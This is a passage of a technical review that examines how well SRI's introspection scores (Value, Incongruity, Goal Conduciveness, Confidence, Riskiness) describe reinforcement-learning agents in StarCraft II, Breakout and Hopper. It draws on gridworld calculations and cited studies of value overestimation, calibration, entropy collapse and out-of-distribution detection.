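The StarCraft agent's high values depend on having Banshee aircraft, and averages over whole runs show the same pattern. Sequeira and colleagues grouped traces with similar scores into seven clusters. The two clusters in which the agent obtained the aircraft had mean Values of 0.04 and 0.00, while the other five ranged from −0.39 to −0.71. The aircraft clusters average only about zero partly because each mean includes the steps before the agent obtained the aircraft.

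Other factors also affect the score, including the agent's distance from the command centre and the health of both forces. The score reflects expected reward, which matches nearness to the goal only if most of the reward comes at the end. In Breakout, the agent earns reward for every brick. The group of traces with the lowest mean Value came late in the game, when the agent was close to clearing the wall. Few bricks were left to earn reward from, and the agent usually lost its last lives before clearing them.

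Sequeira and colleagues also report that Goal Conduciveness separates the StarCraft traces by whether the agent achieved its objectives, but the group averages fit this pattern only loosely. The larger aircraft group averaged 0.19, and the three groups that won siege tanks and then wandered about averaged between 0.00 and 0.02. However, a mixed group, in which marines either attacked an unguarded command centre or died attacking a side building, averaged 0.15. The second aircraft group averaged less, at 0.13, though it has only three traces.

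### Why a mean Incongruity of zero does not rule out random rewards

All three agents had a mean Incongruity of about 0, which Sequeira and Gervasio attribute to a lack of randomness in the rewards. The earlier paper likewise concludes from scores near 0 that most situations were highly predictable.

The wet cell is a counterexample. Nine times in ten the agent reaches C, and the temporal-difference error is 1.9. One time in ten it falls into the pit, and the error is −10 − 7.1 = −17.1. The mean is

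0.9 × 1.9 + 0.1 × (−17.1) = 0

This holds for any correct value function, because V is by definition the average over all the random outcomes. A well-trained value network should therefore have a mean error near zero, however random the rewards are. The randomness appears in the spread of the error, which has a standard deviation of 5.7 in the wet cell, or 0.285 after scaling. In a dry cell, the standard deviation would be 0 for an agent that always moved right.

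The StarCraft task contains random rewards. Gaining units earns reward, but capturing a guarded building does not always bring the agent reinforcements, and the enemy sometimes receives its own at a random moment. Sequeira and Gervasio report high Incongruity when the Banshees or enemy reinforcements arrive, but these events are too rare to affect the mean much. Dividing by the reward range also shrinks the scores, because the large reward for capturing the command centre widens that range.

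Goal Conduciveness also had a mean of about 0, which they take as a sign that the value functions had no abrupt changes. But sharp rises and falls would cancel out in the same way.

The spread of the errors reflects more than chance in the environment. It also includes errors caused by the agent's own actions, such as bumping into the wall, and by a value network that is too high in some states and too low in others. To isolate chance, an analyst would have to compare the errors from many repetitions of the same action in the same state.

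### Consistent estimates can still be wrong

A mean error near zero is weaker evidence that the value network is accurate than it seems. Suppose the network overestimates every cell of the wet grid by 5. At each step before the last, the overestimates of the current and next cells almost cancel, so Incongruity shifts by only −0.025. The mistake shows clearly only when the run ends, because there is no next estimate to cancel it. Value and Goal Conduciveness would not change, because min-max scaling removes any constant shift.

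*Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues, 2022) analyses this cancellation in general. It studies the Bellman error, the average temporal-difference error for a given state and action over all random outcomes. With γ = 0.99, a value function that is 100 too high everywhere has a Bellman error of 1. A function whose errors are randomly +1 or −1 has an average Bellman error of the same size, although its errors are a hundred times smaller.

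Missing data makes matters worse. If the recordings include a step into a state but nothing after it, the network can give the two states values that are perfectly consistent with each other but both wrong. In Fujimoto and colleagues' experiments, training a network to minimise the Bellman error directly produced the smallest Bellman errors, but its values were less accurate than those of a network trained by a standard iterative method. This happened even with a million steps of data from the policy they were evaluating.

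Training statistics can mislead in a similar way. Many critics learn from a target that includes their own earlier estimates, a practice called bootstrapping. In experiments on mathematical reasoning, *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026) found that a critic trained this way, and so partly predicting its own estimates, soon explained nearly all the variance in its target while training remained unstable. Training was more stable when the critic learned from the final reward instead.

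A stricter check groups states by their predicted value. *Bellman Calibration for V-Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (van der Laan and Kallus, 2025) defines a value function as calibrated if the temporal-difference error averages zero among states that receive the same prediction. This would catch a network that is too optimistic about its best situations and too pessimistic about its worst, even though its overall mean error could still be zero. An analyst could run this test on SRI's recordings by averaging Incongruity at each level of Value.

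Calibration is necessary for an accurate value function but not sufficient. Suppose a network assigns the value 5 to two equally common states, each one step from the end of an episode, and one always gives a reward of 9 while the other always gives 1. The prediction is right on average but off by 4 in each state. Van der Laan and Kallus show that the total error depends on the calibration error and on the error that would remain in the best forecast based only on the network's output. Their correction method adjusts the output after training, so it can reduce the calibration error but can't separate two states that the network gave the same value.

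Their experiments fit this account. In artificial tasks where they had stopped training too early, the correction reduced the squared value error by about 20%. On recorded data from the Hopper robot, it reduced the calibration error of a better-trained Q-function to 77% of its original size, but reduced the error in estimating each policy's overall value only to 98%. They note that researchers have studied calibration much less for long-term value predictions than for ordinary supervised learning.

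### Overestimation

The most direct test of V is to compare it with the return the agent actually went on to receive. A single comparison is weak evidence in a random environment, but the average difference over many runs shows whether the network tends to overestimate. SRI had the rewards and estimates for 1,000 traces of each agent, but neither paper reports this comparison.

Q-learning is known to overestimate values because its update uses the largest of several noisy estimates. Suppose four moves are all truly worth 8, and each estimate is independently 1 too high or 1 too low with equal probability. The largest estimate is 9 unless all four are too low, which has a 1 in 16 chance, so its average is 8.875. The update then passes this excess back to earlier states.

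*Gradual Transition from Bellman Optimality Operator to Bellman Operator* (2025) demonstrated overestimation by adding zero-mean noise to the Q-values during training. Q-learning settled on values that were too high, while a method that averages over the policy's actions instead of taking the maximum was hardly affected.

More experience reduces the bias. For a task with a single choice among k actions, *ADDQ* (2025) proves that the overestimation after n episodes is at least of the order σ√(k log k)/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of the reward. Doubling σ doubles this lower bound, and quadrupling the number of episodes halves it. Lee (2026), in *Sign-Separated Asymmetric Finite-Time Error Analysis of Q-Learning*, derives separate bounds for positive and negative errors and finds that taking the maximum over actions can amplify the positive ones, though not necessarily in every training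 run.

Among SRI's agents, the Breakout agent is the most clearly exposed to the bias that comes from taking a maximum over actions, because it learned by a form of Q-learning. The StarCraft critic avoids this source of bias because it estimates the value of the agent's own policy and takes no maximum.

Recent comparisons of estimated values with realised returns confirm that overestimation persists in larger systems. *QSIM* (2026) made this comparison on several maps of a StarCraft benchmark for cooperating agents. QMIX, a widely used method that combines the agents' Q-values, came to overestimate returns substantially during training. Replacing the maximum with an average weighted towards similar actions reduced the overestimation.

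*Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) studied a real robot arm that a person could take over when it went wrong. The standard method's critic overestimated the return during poor stretches of runs that later succeeded, by 0.019 to 0.114 across all five tasks. An operator would most want the value to drop during these stretches. The paper's corrected critic underestimated the return instead, by 0.042 to 0.152, and the average success rate rose from 58.0% to 82.5%.

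In four of the five tasks, the corrected critic's estimates were further from the realised return than the standard critic's. A critic can therefore be better for training without predicting returns more accurately. The comparison is also hard to interpret because these returns include the person's help. As with the supervised gridworld agent, an estimate that is too low for the robot with its helper may be about right for the robot alone.

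### Value estimates under changed conditions

A value network may also give normal-looking values in situations absent from its training data. Duan, He and colleagues (2025), in *State Combinatorial Generalization In Decision Making With Conditional Diffusion Models*, trained a driving agent on recorded runs through a roundabout and tested it with new combinations of familiar vehicles. They plotted its Q-values beside the actual returns in successful and failed runs. The Q-values were much the same for new combinations as for familiar ones, so an operator watching the Value score would have seen little cause for concern. They interpret this similarity as a sign of memorising.

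*Rethinking Value Function Learning for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Moon, Lee and Song, 2022) found that value networks are more prone to memorise when they train on many visually different environments. Updating the value network less often, with more data each time, improved results in new environments. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) compared two kinds of value network for language models, a generative critic and a conventional one, on data increasingly unlike their training data. The generative critic was modestly more accurate on familiar data, and its squared error was over 50% lower on a set of unfamiliar competition problems.

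A single image can leave out information that affects the return. A still frame of Breakout doesn't show whether the ball is rising or falling, so that agent receives four frames. Fei and colleagues point out that most critics for robots see only one, and they found that adding earlier frames alone did not reliably help. They therefore trained their critic to predict the next state as well as the return. One robot policy trained with it succeeded in 64.4% of unfamiliar test cases, compared with 49.3% for the same policy trained with an ordinary critic. This evidence is indirect because it measures the policy's success, not the accuracy of the critic's values.

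A network can also forecast well in training but assign high value to the wrong thing elsewhere. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the critic gave a higher value to the wall at the end of a level than to the coin the agent was meant to collect.

### Value as a measure of progress in robots

Robotics researchers often use "value" for an estimate of how much of a task is complete. *ROVER* (2025), for example, defines it as a number from 0 to 1 that depends on the current observation and the goal. The estimate usually comes from a side model that watches video, not from the agent's own critic. Progress and expected return can differ. A robot that has carried a cup nine tenths of the way and is about to drop it has high progress but low expected return.

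Like Goal Conduciveness, these models are meant to show whether an agent is getting closer to its goal. *RoboValue* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) tests how well they do this on 35 manipulation tasks, 15 simulated and 20 real. One test measures whether a model's values rise in the right order during a successful run. Another plays a recording forwards and then backwards, so the values should rise and then fall. A model that merely raised its estimate as time passed would score 100 on the first test and 0 on the second.

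TOPReward-32B, which scores how likely a vision-language model is to answer that the task is complete, got 93.59 on the first test and 25.32 on the second, so much of its apparent skill came from the passage of time. The problem is avoidable, since the general-purpose model GPT-6.1 Sol scored 98.51 and 96.23. Nobody has published reversal test results for SRI's agents, and a high Goal Conduciveness during successful runs is not a substitute for them.

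Liu and colleagues also tested whether a fall in value can locate a failure. They took the start of the largest fall as the model's estimate of when the error began. In standard conditions, even the best model, Flora, was off by 25% of the run's length on average. In one example, a model's value dropped near the true error, but it had already dropped by more while the robot was working normally.

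Recovery from errors was even harder to track. After an error, the value should fall, rise while the robot tries to correct the error, and then rise further if the attempt succeeds or fall again if it fails. The best model got the whole sequence right in 39% of cases. Several models responded more reliably to the attempt than to its failure, so an operator could see a rising value while the error remained.

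*ViVa* (2026) tries to make progress estimates more reliable by having the model predict the robot's future body position along with its progress. Robots trained with its estimates reached an average success rate of 80%. This shows that the estimates are useful for training, but the experiments with the robot arm showed that useful estimates aren't necessarily accurate forecasts.

Most of the RoboValue tests check the order or direction of the values, because different models use different scales. A model can therefore do well on them even if a value of 0.8 has no fixed meaning. Even the order can depend on the surroundings. When Liu and colleagues changed the lighting, clutter and appearance of the scene, GPT-6.1 Sol's score on the forward test fell from 98.51 to 97.38, while the score of TOPReward-8B, a smaller version of TOPReward-32B, fell from 81.54 to 63.94.

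## Confidence in the choice of action

Confidence measures how strongly an agent's policy favours some actions over others. If the agent has a policy network, confidence can be calculated from the action probabilities alone, so errors in V(s) do not enter the calculation. Sequeira and Gervasio propose using it to find moments when an agent should ask a person for guidance, and parts of a task on which it needs more training. Both uses assume that the probabilities are spread out because the agent doesn't know what to do, but they can also be spread out for other reasons.

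### The formula for a fixed set of actions

Confidence is 1 − 2J, where J is the normalised entropy of the action probabilities. Suppose an agent gives its four actions the probabilities 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The most likely action contributes −0.7 × ln 0.7 = 0.250 to the entropy and each of the others contributes 0.230, for a total of 0.940. Dividing by ln 4 = 1.386 gives a J of 0.68, so Confidence is −0.36.

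| Action probabilities | J | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.76 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.68 | −0.36 |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 1 | −1 |

If an agent chooses one of four actions 70% of the time and the other three equally often, its Confidence is lower than that of an agent that splits evenly between two actions and never chooses the others. With the remaining probability spread equally, the most likely action needs a probability of about 81% for Confidence to reach 0.

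The result also depends on how many actions the agent can choose from. An even split between two actions gives −1 if the agent has only those two, 0 if it has four and 0.40 if it has ten. The Breakout agent has four actions, while the StarCraft II agent has more than ten orders for each type of unit. Sequeira and Gervasio report a mean Confidence of about 0 for the StarCraft II agent and a lower one for the Breakout agent, but part of that difference may come from the StarCraft II agent having more orders to choose from.

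For value-based agents such as the Breakout one, the score also depends on the formula that converts Q-values into probabilities. The softmax, a common choice, makes each probability proportional to exp(Q/α), where the temperature α sets how strongly differences in Q-value affect the probabilities. In cell B of the dry gridworld, the Q-values are 9 for moving right, 8.1 for bumping into the wall, 7.29 for going back and −10 for the pit.

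| Temperature α | Probability of moving right | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9999 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.63 | −0.28 |
| 10 | 0.34 | −0.79 |

The agent's estimates are correct and identical in all three rows. Such an agent's Confidence is almost impossible to interpret without the temperature, and Sequeira and Gervasio do not give the conversion they used for Breakout.

### The substitute for continuous actions

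A robot's joint can apply any torque within a range, so the agent has no list of probabilities from which to compute J. Policies for such actions usually output the mean and spread of a bell curve, from which the agent draws its torque. Entropy has a continuous version, h = −∫ f(x) ln f(x) dx, where f is the probability density, but h can't simply replace J because it can be negative and changes with the units.

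SRI instead uses a coefficient that Kostal and Marsalek proposed in 2010 for the timing of nerve impulses. Tomar and Kostal (2021), in *Variability and Randomness of the Instantaneous Firing Rate*, give the formula:

C = exp(h − 1) / mean

*Variability Measures of Positive Random Variables* (Kostal, Lansky and Pokora, 2011) describes the coefficient C as a measure of how evenly probability is distributed over the possible values. The paper defines C for quantities that are always positive, such as the interval between two impulses. For these, C is at most 1, and equals 1 only for the exponential distribution.

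Torques can be negative, and their mean can be zero. For a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the numerator of C is 1.52σ. Take a joint with a σ of 0.1. If the mean torque is 0.5, C is 0.30 and Confidence is 0.39. If the mean torque is 0.2, C rises to 0.76 and Confidence falls to −0.52, although the policy's spread is unchanged. At a mean of 0.1, Confidence would be −2.04, which is off the scale, and at 0 it is undefined. SRI's program must handle these cases somehow, but the paper names the coefficient without giving an adapted formula. Without checking the code, we can't tell whether a low score for a joint reflects an unsettled policy or a small mean torque.

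### Four meanings of "confident"

A person who is confident about a decision usually has a clear preference, believes it is the right one, expects to succeed and knows the situation well. An agent can have some of these without the others, and Confidence measures only how clear its preference is.

An action's probability is not the agent's estimate of the chance that the action is best. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, note that when an agent can observe the full state, the policy with the highest expected return is deterministic. In cell B, training on reward alone pushes the probability of moving right towards 1. It would do so even if bumping into the wall were worth almost as much, though more slowly. A probability of 0.97 may therefore mean only that training stopped before it reached 0.99.

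Confidence does not measure the agent's chance of success. The agent in cell B should move right whether the floor is dry or wet, and its Confidence could be 0.76 in both cases, even though one crossing in ten ends in the pit when the floor is wet. Confidence can also be low when success is certain. If two safe routes of equal length lead to the goal, an agent that is equally likely to take either has a Confidence of 0 and succeeds every time.

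As for knowledge of the situation, nothing in the formula prevents the probabilities from having a sharp peak in an unfamiliar room.

An analyst could still check whether Confidence predicts success for a particular agent by running a calibration test like the one for value functions. The analyst would group the recorded steps by their Confidence and count how many runs in each group went on to succeed. If, for example, 90% of runs succeeded after scores above 0.7 and 40% after scores below 0, an operator could use the score as a rough forecast for that agent in those conditions. SRI's papers report no such test, although their averages for groups of StarCraft traces hint at what the result might be.

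### Why the best agent had the lowest score

Hopper was the most reliable of SRI's three agents, yet its mean Confidence was −0.8, with a standard deviation of 0.27. A system set to request an operator's help whenever Confidence fell below 0 would have done so almost constantly, even though the robot was hopping well.

The score differed between joints and over time. It was highest for the foot joint, where it rose and fell in a regular cycle with peaks of about 0.3. Sequeira and Gervasio watched the videos and found that Confidence in the foot joint increased as the robot prepared to jump and was lowest in mid-air. They consider this reasonable, since the foot has little effect when it isn't touching the ground. They think the average is low because Hopper and Breakout are cyclic tasks in which the choice of action often makes little difference. In Breakout, for instance, moving the paddle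 left or right matters only when the ball is about to reach it.

Another explanation is the entropy bonus that Soft Actor-Critic, Hopper's training algorithm, adds to the reward at every step:

reward with bonus = r(s,a) + α × entropy of π in s

With this bonus, the ideal policy gives each action a probability proportional to exp(Q/α), where Q includes future bonuses. This is the same softmax as in the gridworld table, so a high temperature α lowers Confidence however well the agent knows its task. According to Haarnoja and colleagues, the policy also gives equal probability to actions that seem equally attractive. The bonus rewards the agent for spreading its choices this way, whereas an agent trained on reward alone would earn just as much by always choosing the same one of those actions.

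Many versions of SAC adjust the temperature automatically to hold the average entropy near a target. According to *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithm with Truly-satisfied Inequality Constraint* (2023), the temperature rises when the policy is too deterministic and falls when it is too random. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives the usual target as minus the number of action dimensions, or −3 for Hopper's three joints. If torques run from −1 to 1, one joint's torque spread evenly over about 18% of that range would have an entropy of −1, a third of the target. Sequeira and Gervasio do not say whether their agent used automatic adjustment. If it did, its average entropy was mostly determined by the target its developers chose.

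The pattern within each hop could still carry information. Haarnoja and colleagues constrain only the policy's average entropy, so the policy can stay random where the best action is unclear and become more deterministic where good and bad actions differ sharply. Most likely, the bonus largely determines the overall level of Confidence, while the task determines when it rises and falls.

However, the formula for continuous actions could produce such a pattern by itself. If a joint's entropy stays at −1 throughout the hop and the program divides by the size of the mean torque, a mean torque of 0.15 would give a Confidence of −0.8, and a mean torque of 0.39 would give 0.3. The Confidence score of a foot that pushes hard before a jump and relaxes in the air would therefore rise and fall even if the spread of its policy never changed.

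Researchers could separate these explanations by training several Hopper agents that differ only in their target entropy, keeping those that hop equally well, and scoring them on the same recorded states. If the entropy bonus sets the level of Confidence, mean Confidence should rise as the target falls, with no change in performance. To test the paper's explanation, they could replace the foot's torque with a random one for a few steps, either just before a jump or in mid-air. If the explanation is right, this should reduce reward a lot before the jump and hardly at all in mid-air. They would also need to record the mean and standard deviation of each torque to see which one changes the score.

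Even when a policy is spread out, the entropy that Confidence measures may have no effect on what the robot does. Haarnoja and colleagues, for example, tested their SAC agents on simulated tasks by always taking the mean action instead of sampling from the policy.

### Aircraft and siege tanks in StarCraft II

Sequeira and colleagues found that the StarCraft agent was highly confident when giving orders to Banshee aircraft and much less so with siege tanks. They conclude that the agent had not learned well what to do with the tanks. The averages for their seven groups of traces fit this:

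| What happened in the group | Mean Confidence |
|---|---|
| Marines won aircraft, which destroyed the command centre | 0.36 |
| The same, but all the marines died (three traces) | 0.72 |
| Marines attacked an unguarded command centre, or died attacking a side building | 0.31 |
| Marauders attacked the command centre or a side building and failed | 0.03 |
| Marines took both side buildings, won tanks and wandered about | −0.25 |
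| Marines won tanks and died in a second attack, and the tanks wandered about | −0.26 |
| Marauders won tanks and wandered about | −0.37 |

All three groups with tanks have negative averages, and videos of tanks wandering about support the idea that the agent lacked a plan for them. SRI designed the score to find this sort of weakness. The agent seldom had aircraft in the test runs, so the contrast between aircraft and tanks also suggests that Confidence does not simply measure experience.

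Confidence is also only loosely related to success in the table. The group in which marines either attacked an unguarded target or died has an average of 0.31, close to the 0.36 of the group in which aircraft destroyed the command centre. Runs in which marauders failed still have a higher average than every group with tanks. The average is highest for runs in which the agent had lost all its marines, perhaps because few decisions remained and the aircraft had an obvious target.

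A low score for tanks could also mean that no order was much better than any other. Tanks travel on the ground, where obstacles can block the lanes. If they couldn't reach the command centre, the agent could spread probability over several useless orders with little effect on its results. More training with tanks would help to decide between the two explanations, because the agent's Confidence and results should both improve if it had not learned to use tanks, but change little if the orders were equivalent.

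Mean Confidence also fell during a run. Sequeira and colleagues describe an agent that tends to achieve its objectives in the first half and then wanders, incurring the small penalty for each step. Successful runs may also end sooner. If the average at each step includes only runs still in progress, it would fall as the successful runs dropped out, even if Confidence never fell within any single run.

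### Policies that become certain too early

Training can raise Confidence without making the agent better. In a grid with two safe routes to the goal, one of four moves and one of six, the agent may find the longer one first. Training then makes the moves along that route more probable, so the agent explores less and has fewer chances to find the shorter one. It may end up with a Confidence of 0.76 in every cell it visits and a return of 0.9⁵ × 10 = 5.90, although the shorter route would have returned 7.29.

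Researchers call this entropy collapse. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) notes that the problem has a long history in reinforcement learning. The classic remedies are entropy bonuses and limits on how far the policy may move from a reference policy, but they can make training less stable or reduce the reward the policy achieves.

Most recent studies of collapse concern language models, for which an action is the choice of the next token (a word or part of a word). *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a training run in which a search agent's entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps as the agent stopped exploring. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and natural logarithms, SRI's Confidence score would rise only from 0.97 to 0.99. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) also found a sharp early drop in entropy in training without measures to prevent it.

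A collapsed model may still have abilities that it rarely uses. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) compared models that had imitated example solutions for different lengths of time before reinforcement learning. At step 10, one measure of entropy was 4.3 times as high in a briefly trained model as in the one trained longest, and by step 400 it was 12.3 times as high. The set of problems the models could solve changed little, but they produced correct solutions less often. This kind of training compares the rewards of different attempts at a problem, so the model stops learning from a problem once nearly all attempts earn the same reward.

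Entropy also falls when learning succeeds. *Long-MDR* (2026), which trains research agents, therefore diagnoses collapse only when entropy keeps falling after the reward has stopped rising. It then resumes training from an earlier copy of the model, with a stronger entropy bonus and a lower learning rate. It doesn't use the stronger bonus from the start because the agent already explores plenty early in training, and more pressure to explore could disturb newly learned successes.

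Training can also fail when entropy rises rather than falls. *Diagnosing and Stabilizing RLVR Training through Entropy Dynamics* (2026) examined runs in which the reward fell by more than half within 50 training steps and stayed low. Entropy rose sharply as these failures began, in both models and on both datasets. Holding back the updates likely to raise entropy most made training more stable, while holding back those likely to lower it most made the failure happen sooner. *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) calls the harmful fall in entropy "entropy collapse" and the harmful rise "entropy explosion".

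Confidence would rise during training in both a healthy run and a collapsing one, so a developer would need the reward to tell them apart. These studies track averages during the training of language models, so they don't directly test step-by-step scores from a finished game-playing agent. But they suggest that high average Confidence in such an agent is weak evidence of skill unless its developers know how it became so high.

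### Using policy entropy to detect unfamiliar levels

*Policy Entropy for Out-of-Distribution Classification* (Sedlmeier, Müller and colleagues, 2020) tested whether entropy can reveal that an agent is in an unfamiliar situation. Its method, PEOC, treats high policy entropy as a sign that the state is new. The reasoning is that good behaviour is usually not random, so training should lower the entropy in the states the agent meets, while other states should keep a higher entropy.

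The researchers used CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin at the far right. The game can generate any number of levels. In each of 40 repetitions, they trained an agent on four levels for 2.5 million steps. Only eight agents reached the maximum return, and the researchers discarded the rest. They then ran each remaining agent on its own four levels and on new ones, and measured how well entropy separated images of the training levels from images of the new ones.

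| Detector | Median AUROC |
|---|---|
| Entropy of the policy after its first update | 0.74 |
| SO-GAAL | 0.69 |
| Autoencoder | 0.65 |
| MO-GAAL | 0.65 |
| Entropy of the final policy | 0.63 |

The three other detectors are separate models trained on images of the familiar levels. An autoencoder, for example, compresses and reconstructs an image, and a poor reconstruction suggests that the image is new. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance performance.

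The final policy, the one an operator would use, was the worst detector, and its scores varied widely, from 0.52 to 0.76 across the eight agents. The best detector was a copy of the policy saved after the first of 150 updates, which scored from 0.71 to 0.78. That copy could hardly have mastered the levels so early in training, so its success does not support the reasoning behind the method. Sedlmeier and colleagues suggest that the network first learns general visual features, which help to tell levels apart, and later concentrates on those that matter for playing well. An operator would have to keep the early copy and run it alongside the agent.

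The paper describes detection with the early copy as reliable, which seems too generous. Its AUROC of 0.74 means that it ranks a familiar image as newer than an unfamiliar one in about a quarter of pairs. In one repetition, the autoencoder detected more than 40% of the unfamiliar images with no false alarms. An operator who needs to keep false alarms rare might prefer that to a higher AUROC.

Entropy fell on the training levels, as the method requires, but nothing in training keeps it high elsewhere. The same network processes every image, so a strong preference learned on one level can carry over to the next, and sometimes it should. An agent that has learned to jump over pits in general has good reason to favour jumping at a pit in a new level, and a detector that doesn't flag that state has missed the novelty but not a danger. Sedlmeier and colleagues point out that it would be more useful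 to separate new states that the policy can handle from those it can't. Familiar states can also cause false alarms, since entropy can be high on open ground, where it may hardly matter whether the agent jumps. Detectors that measure disagreement within an ensemble avoid these false alarms, because two predictors can make the same prediction about what will happen next even when the agent has no preference between its actions.

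## Riskiness: how much the choice of action matters

Confidence measures how strongly an agent prefers one action, but not how much worse the outcome of another action would be. In cell B of the gridworld, the agent can assign the same low probability to bumping into the wall and to stepping into the pit, which is fatal. SRI designed Riskiness to capture that difference. Sequeira and Gervasio describe it as the impact of the worst case at each step, and want it to highlight situations in which the right and wrong actions lead to very different outcomes.

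### The gap between the best and the worst action

For an agent with a Q-function, Riskiness is the difference in value between its best and its worst action:

Riskiness(s) = max Q(s,a) − min Q(s,a)

In cell B on a dry floor, this gap is 9 − (−10) = 19. In cell A the worst move only leads back to the start, so the gap is 1.54.

The gap measures how much the choice of action matters, which is only one meaning of risk. A situation can also be dangerous because the agent will probably do badly whichever action it takes, which a low V(s) indicates. Or the outcome can be uncertain even after the agent has chosen an action. The spread of the returns measures this uncertainty. The gap can be small even when either of these other risks is large.

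| Situation | Best Q | Worst Q | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell A, dry floor | 8.10 | 6.56 | 1.54 |
| Cell B, dry floor | 9.00 | −10 | 19.00 |
| Cell B, wet floor | 7.10 | −10 | 17.10 |
| Every move leads into the pit | −10 | −10 | 0 |
| Every move wins or loses 10 with equal chance | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Wetting the floor makes cell B more dangerous but shrinks the gap between the values of the best and worst actions, because the best action loses value while the worst can't get any worse. If one crossing in four ended in the pit, the gap would be only 14.25.

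The doomed state in the fourth row is the hardest case for an operator. Once every action leads to the same disaster, the choice no longer matters and the gap is zero, as in an empty corridor. An alarm based on the gap would sound at the last decision that could have saved the run, then stop as soon as the agent chose wrongly. The operator could tell a doomed state from an empty corridor by also checking Value, which should be low in the doomed state if the agent has learned that it is doomed.

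### The version for agents without Q-values

The StarCraft II agent has no Q-function, so SRI computes its Riskiness from the action probabilities. If p₁ is the probability of the most likely action and p₂ that of the second most likely, then

Riskiness = 2(p₁ − p₂) − 1

Sequeira and Gervasio expect this score to usually be similar to Confidence. They hope it will also identify situations in which one action is much less likely than all the others, so that an operator can specify when the agent should never take that action. The formula is poorly suited to that purpose because it leaves out the least likely action.

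| Action probabilities | Riskiness | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.20 | −0.36 |
| 0.7, 0.3, 0, 0 | −0.20 | 0.12 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33, 0.01 | −1 | −0.65 |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | −1 | −1 |

The fifth row is the case the researchers hope to find, where three actions are acceptable and the agent avoids the fourth. Any tie for first place scores −1, the lowest possible score, so this row scores the same as a policy with no preference. Confidence, at least, differs across the last three rows.

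The score also responds weakly to the stakes. Suppose the policy in dry cell B is a softmax of the Q-values with a temperature of 1, which gives a Riskiness of −0.25. Replacing the pit with a solid wall would reduce the Q-gap from 19 to 1.71, but Riskiness would fall only to −0.40. The policy already gives the pit almost no probability, so removing it hardly changes the two largest probabilities.

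SRI's published averages for the StarCraft agent show how much the two scores overlap. These are the figures that Sequeira and colleagues give for their seven groups of traces:

| What happened in the group | Confidence | Riskiness |
|---|---|---|
| Marines won aircraft, which destroyed the command centre | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| The same, but all the marines died | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Marines attacked an unguarded command centre, or died attacking a side building | 0.31 | 0.35 |
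| Marauders attacked and failed | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| Marines took both side buildings, won tanks and wandered about | −0.25 | −0.17 |
| Marines won tanks and died in a second attack | −0.26 | −0.13 |
| Marauders won tanks and wandered about | −0.37 | −0.27 |

The correlation between the two columns is 0.998, and a straight line predicts each group's Riskiness from its Confidence to within about 0.03. Riskiness therefore adds almost no information about these groups beyond Confidence. The two scores may differ more at single steps, since averages over many steps tend to hide differences. Ten of the agent's thirteen scores are versions of Confidence or Riskiness, so an analysis that weighted all thirteen equally would mostly measure how settled the policy was.

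The name "riskiness" is also misleading here. Riskiness is highest in the group where the agent commands aircraft that the command centre's defenders cannot shoot down. A wrong order to those aircraft would probably delay the agent by only a step or two, since it could correct the order at the next step. The score is more likely high because the best action is obvious than because a mistake would be dangerous.

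For the other two agents, it is unclear what the score measures. Sequeira and Gervasio justify the probability version by saying that their algorithm updates the policy directly, but the Breakout agent learned Q-values, and they consider the Q-gap the better measure for such agents. The Hopper agent chooses torques from a continuous range, so it has no second most likely action. Its algorithm does learn a Q-function, so an analyst could compare the Q-values of a sample of torques, but the paper gives no formula for this.

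### Importance and critical states

The Q-gap is older than SRI's framework. In *HIGHLIGHTS*, Amir and Amir (2018) call it the importance of a state and use it to choose which moments of an agent's play to show people. They took it from research on when an agent teaching another should give advice. Their example of an important choice is whether to take a motorway exit, because missing it can mean a long delay, whereas a driver who misses a turn in a city can often take the next one and arrive at about the same time.

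Amir and Amir warn that importance is sensitive to the number of possible actions. One reason is that noise tends to widen the gap between the highest and lowest estimates as the number of actions grows. If all actions are equally good and each estimate is independently 1 too high or 1 too low with equal probability, the average gap is 1 with two actions, 1.75 with four and almost 2 with ten. The choice of action can therefore appear to matter a lot to an agent with many actions, even when it makes no difference.

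Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, define a critical state as one in which acting at random would produce a much worse result than acting optimally. They compare the best action with the average one:

max Q(s,a) − average Q(s,a) > t

The developer chooses the threshold t. In dry cell B, the best value minus the average is 9 − 3.60 = 5.40. If three of the four moves led into the pit, this difference would be 14.25, but the best-minus-worst gap would still be 19. The average therefore depends on how many alternatives are bad, which matters if the agent's mistakes are spread over all of them.

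For agents that have only a policy, Huang and colleagues also define a state as critical if the entropy of the action probabilities is below a threshold. For a fixed set of actions, this is the same as requiring high Confidence. They trained their agents with Soft Actor-Critic, which adds an entropy bonus, because training on reward alone can make a policy almost deterministic everywhere, and every state would then count as critical.

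Even then, they found the Q-based definition more reliable, because a policy can exploit features of the environment, such as clipping, to earn the bonus. Suppose a robot's motor accepts torques from −1 to 1 and treats anything larger as 1. If a policy draws its torque from a wide bell curve centred on 5, its distribution has high entropy, but the motor almost always applies a torque of exactly 1.

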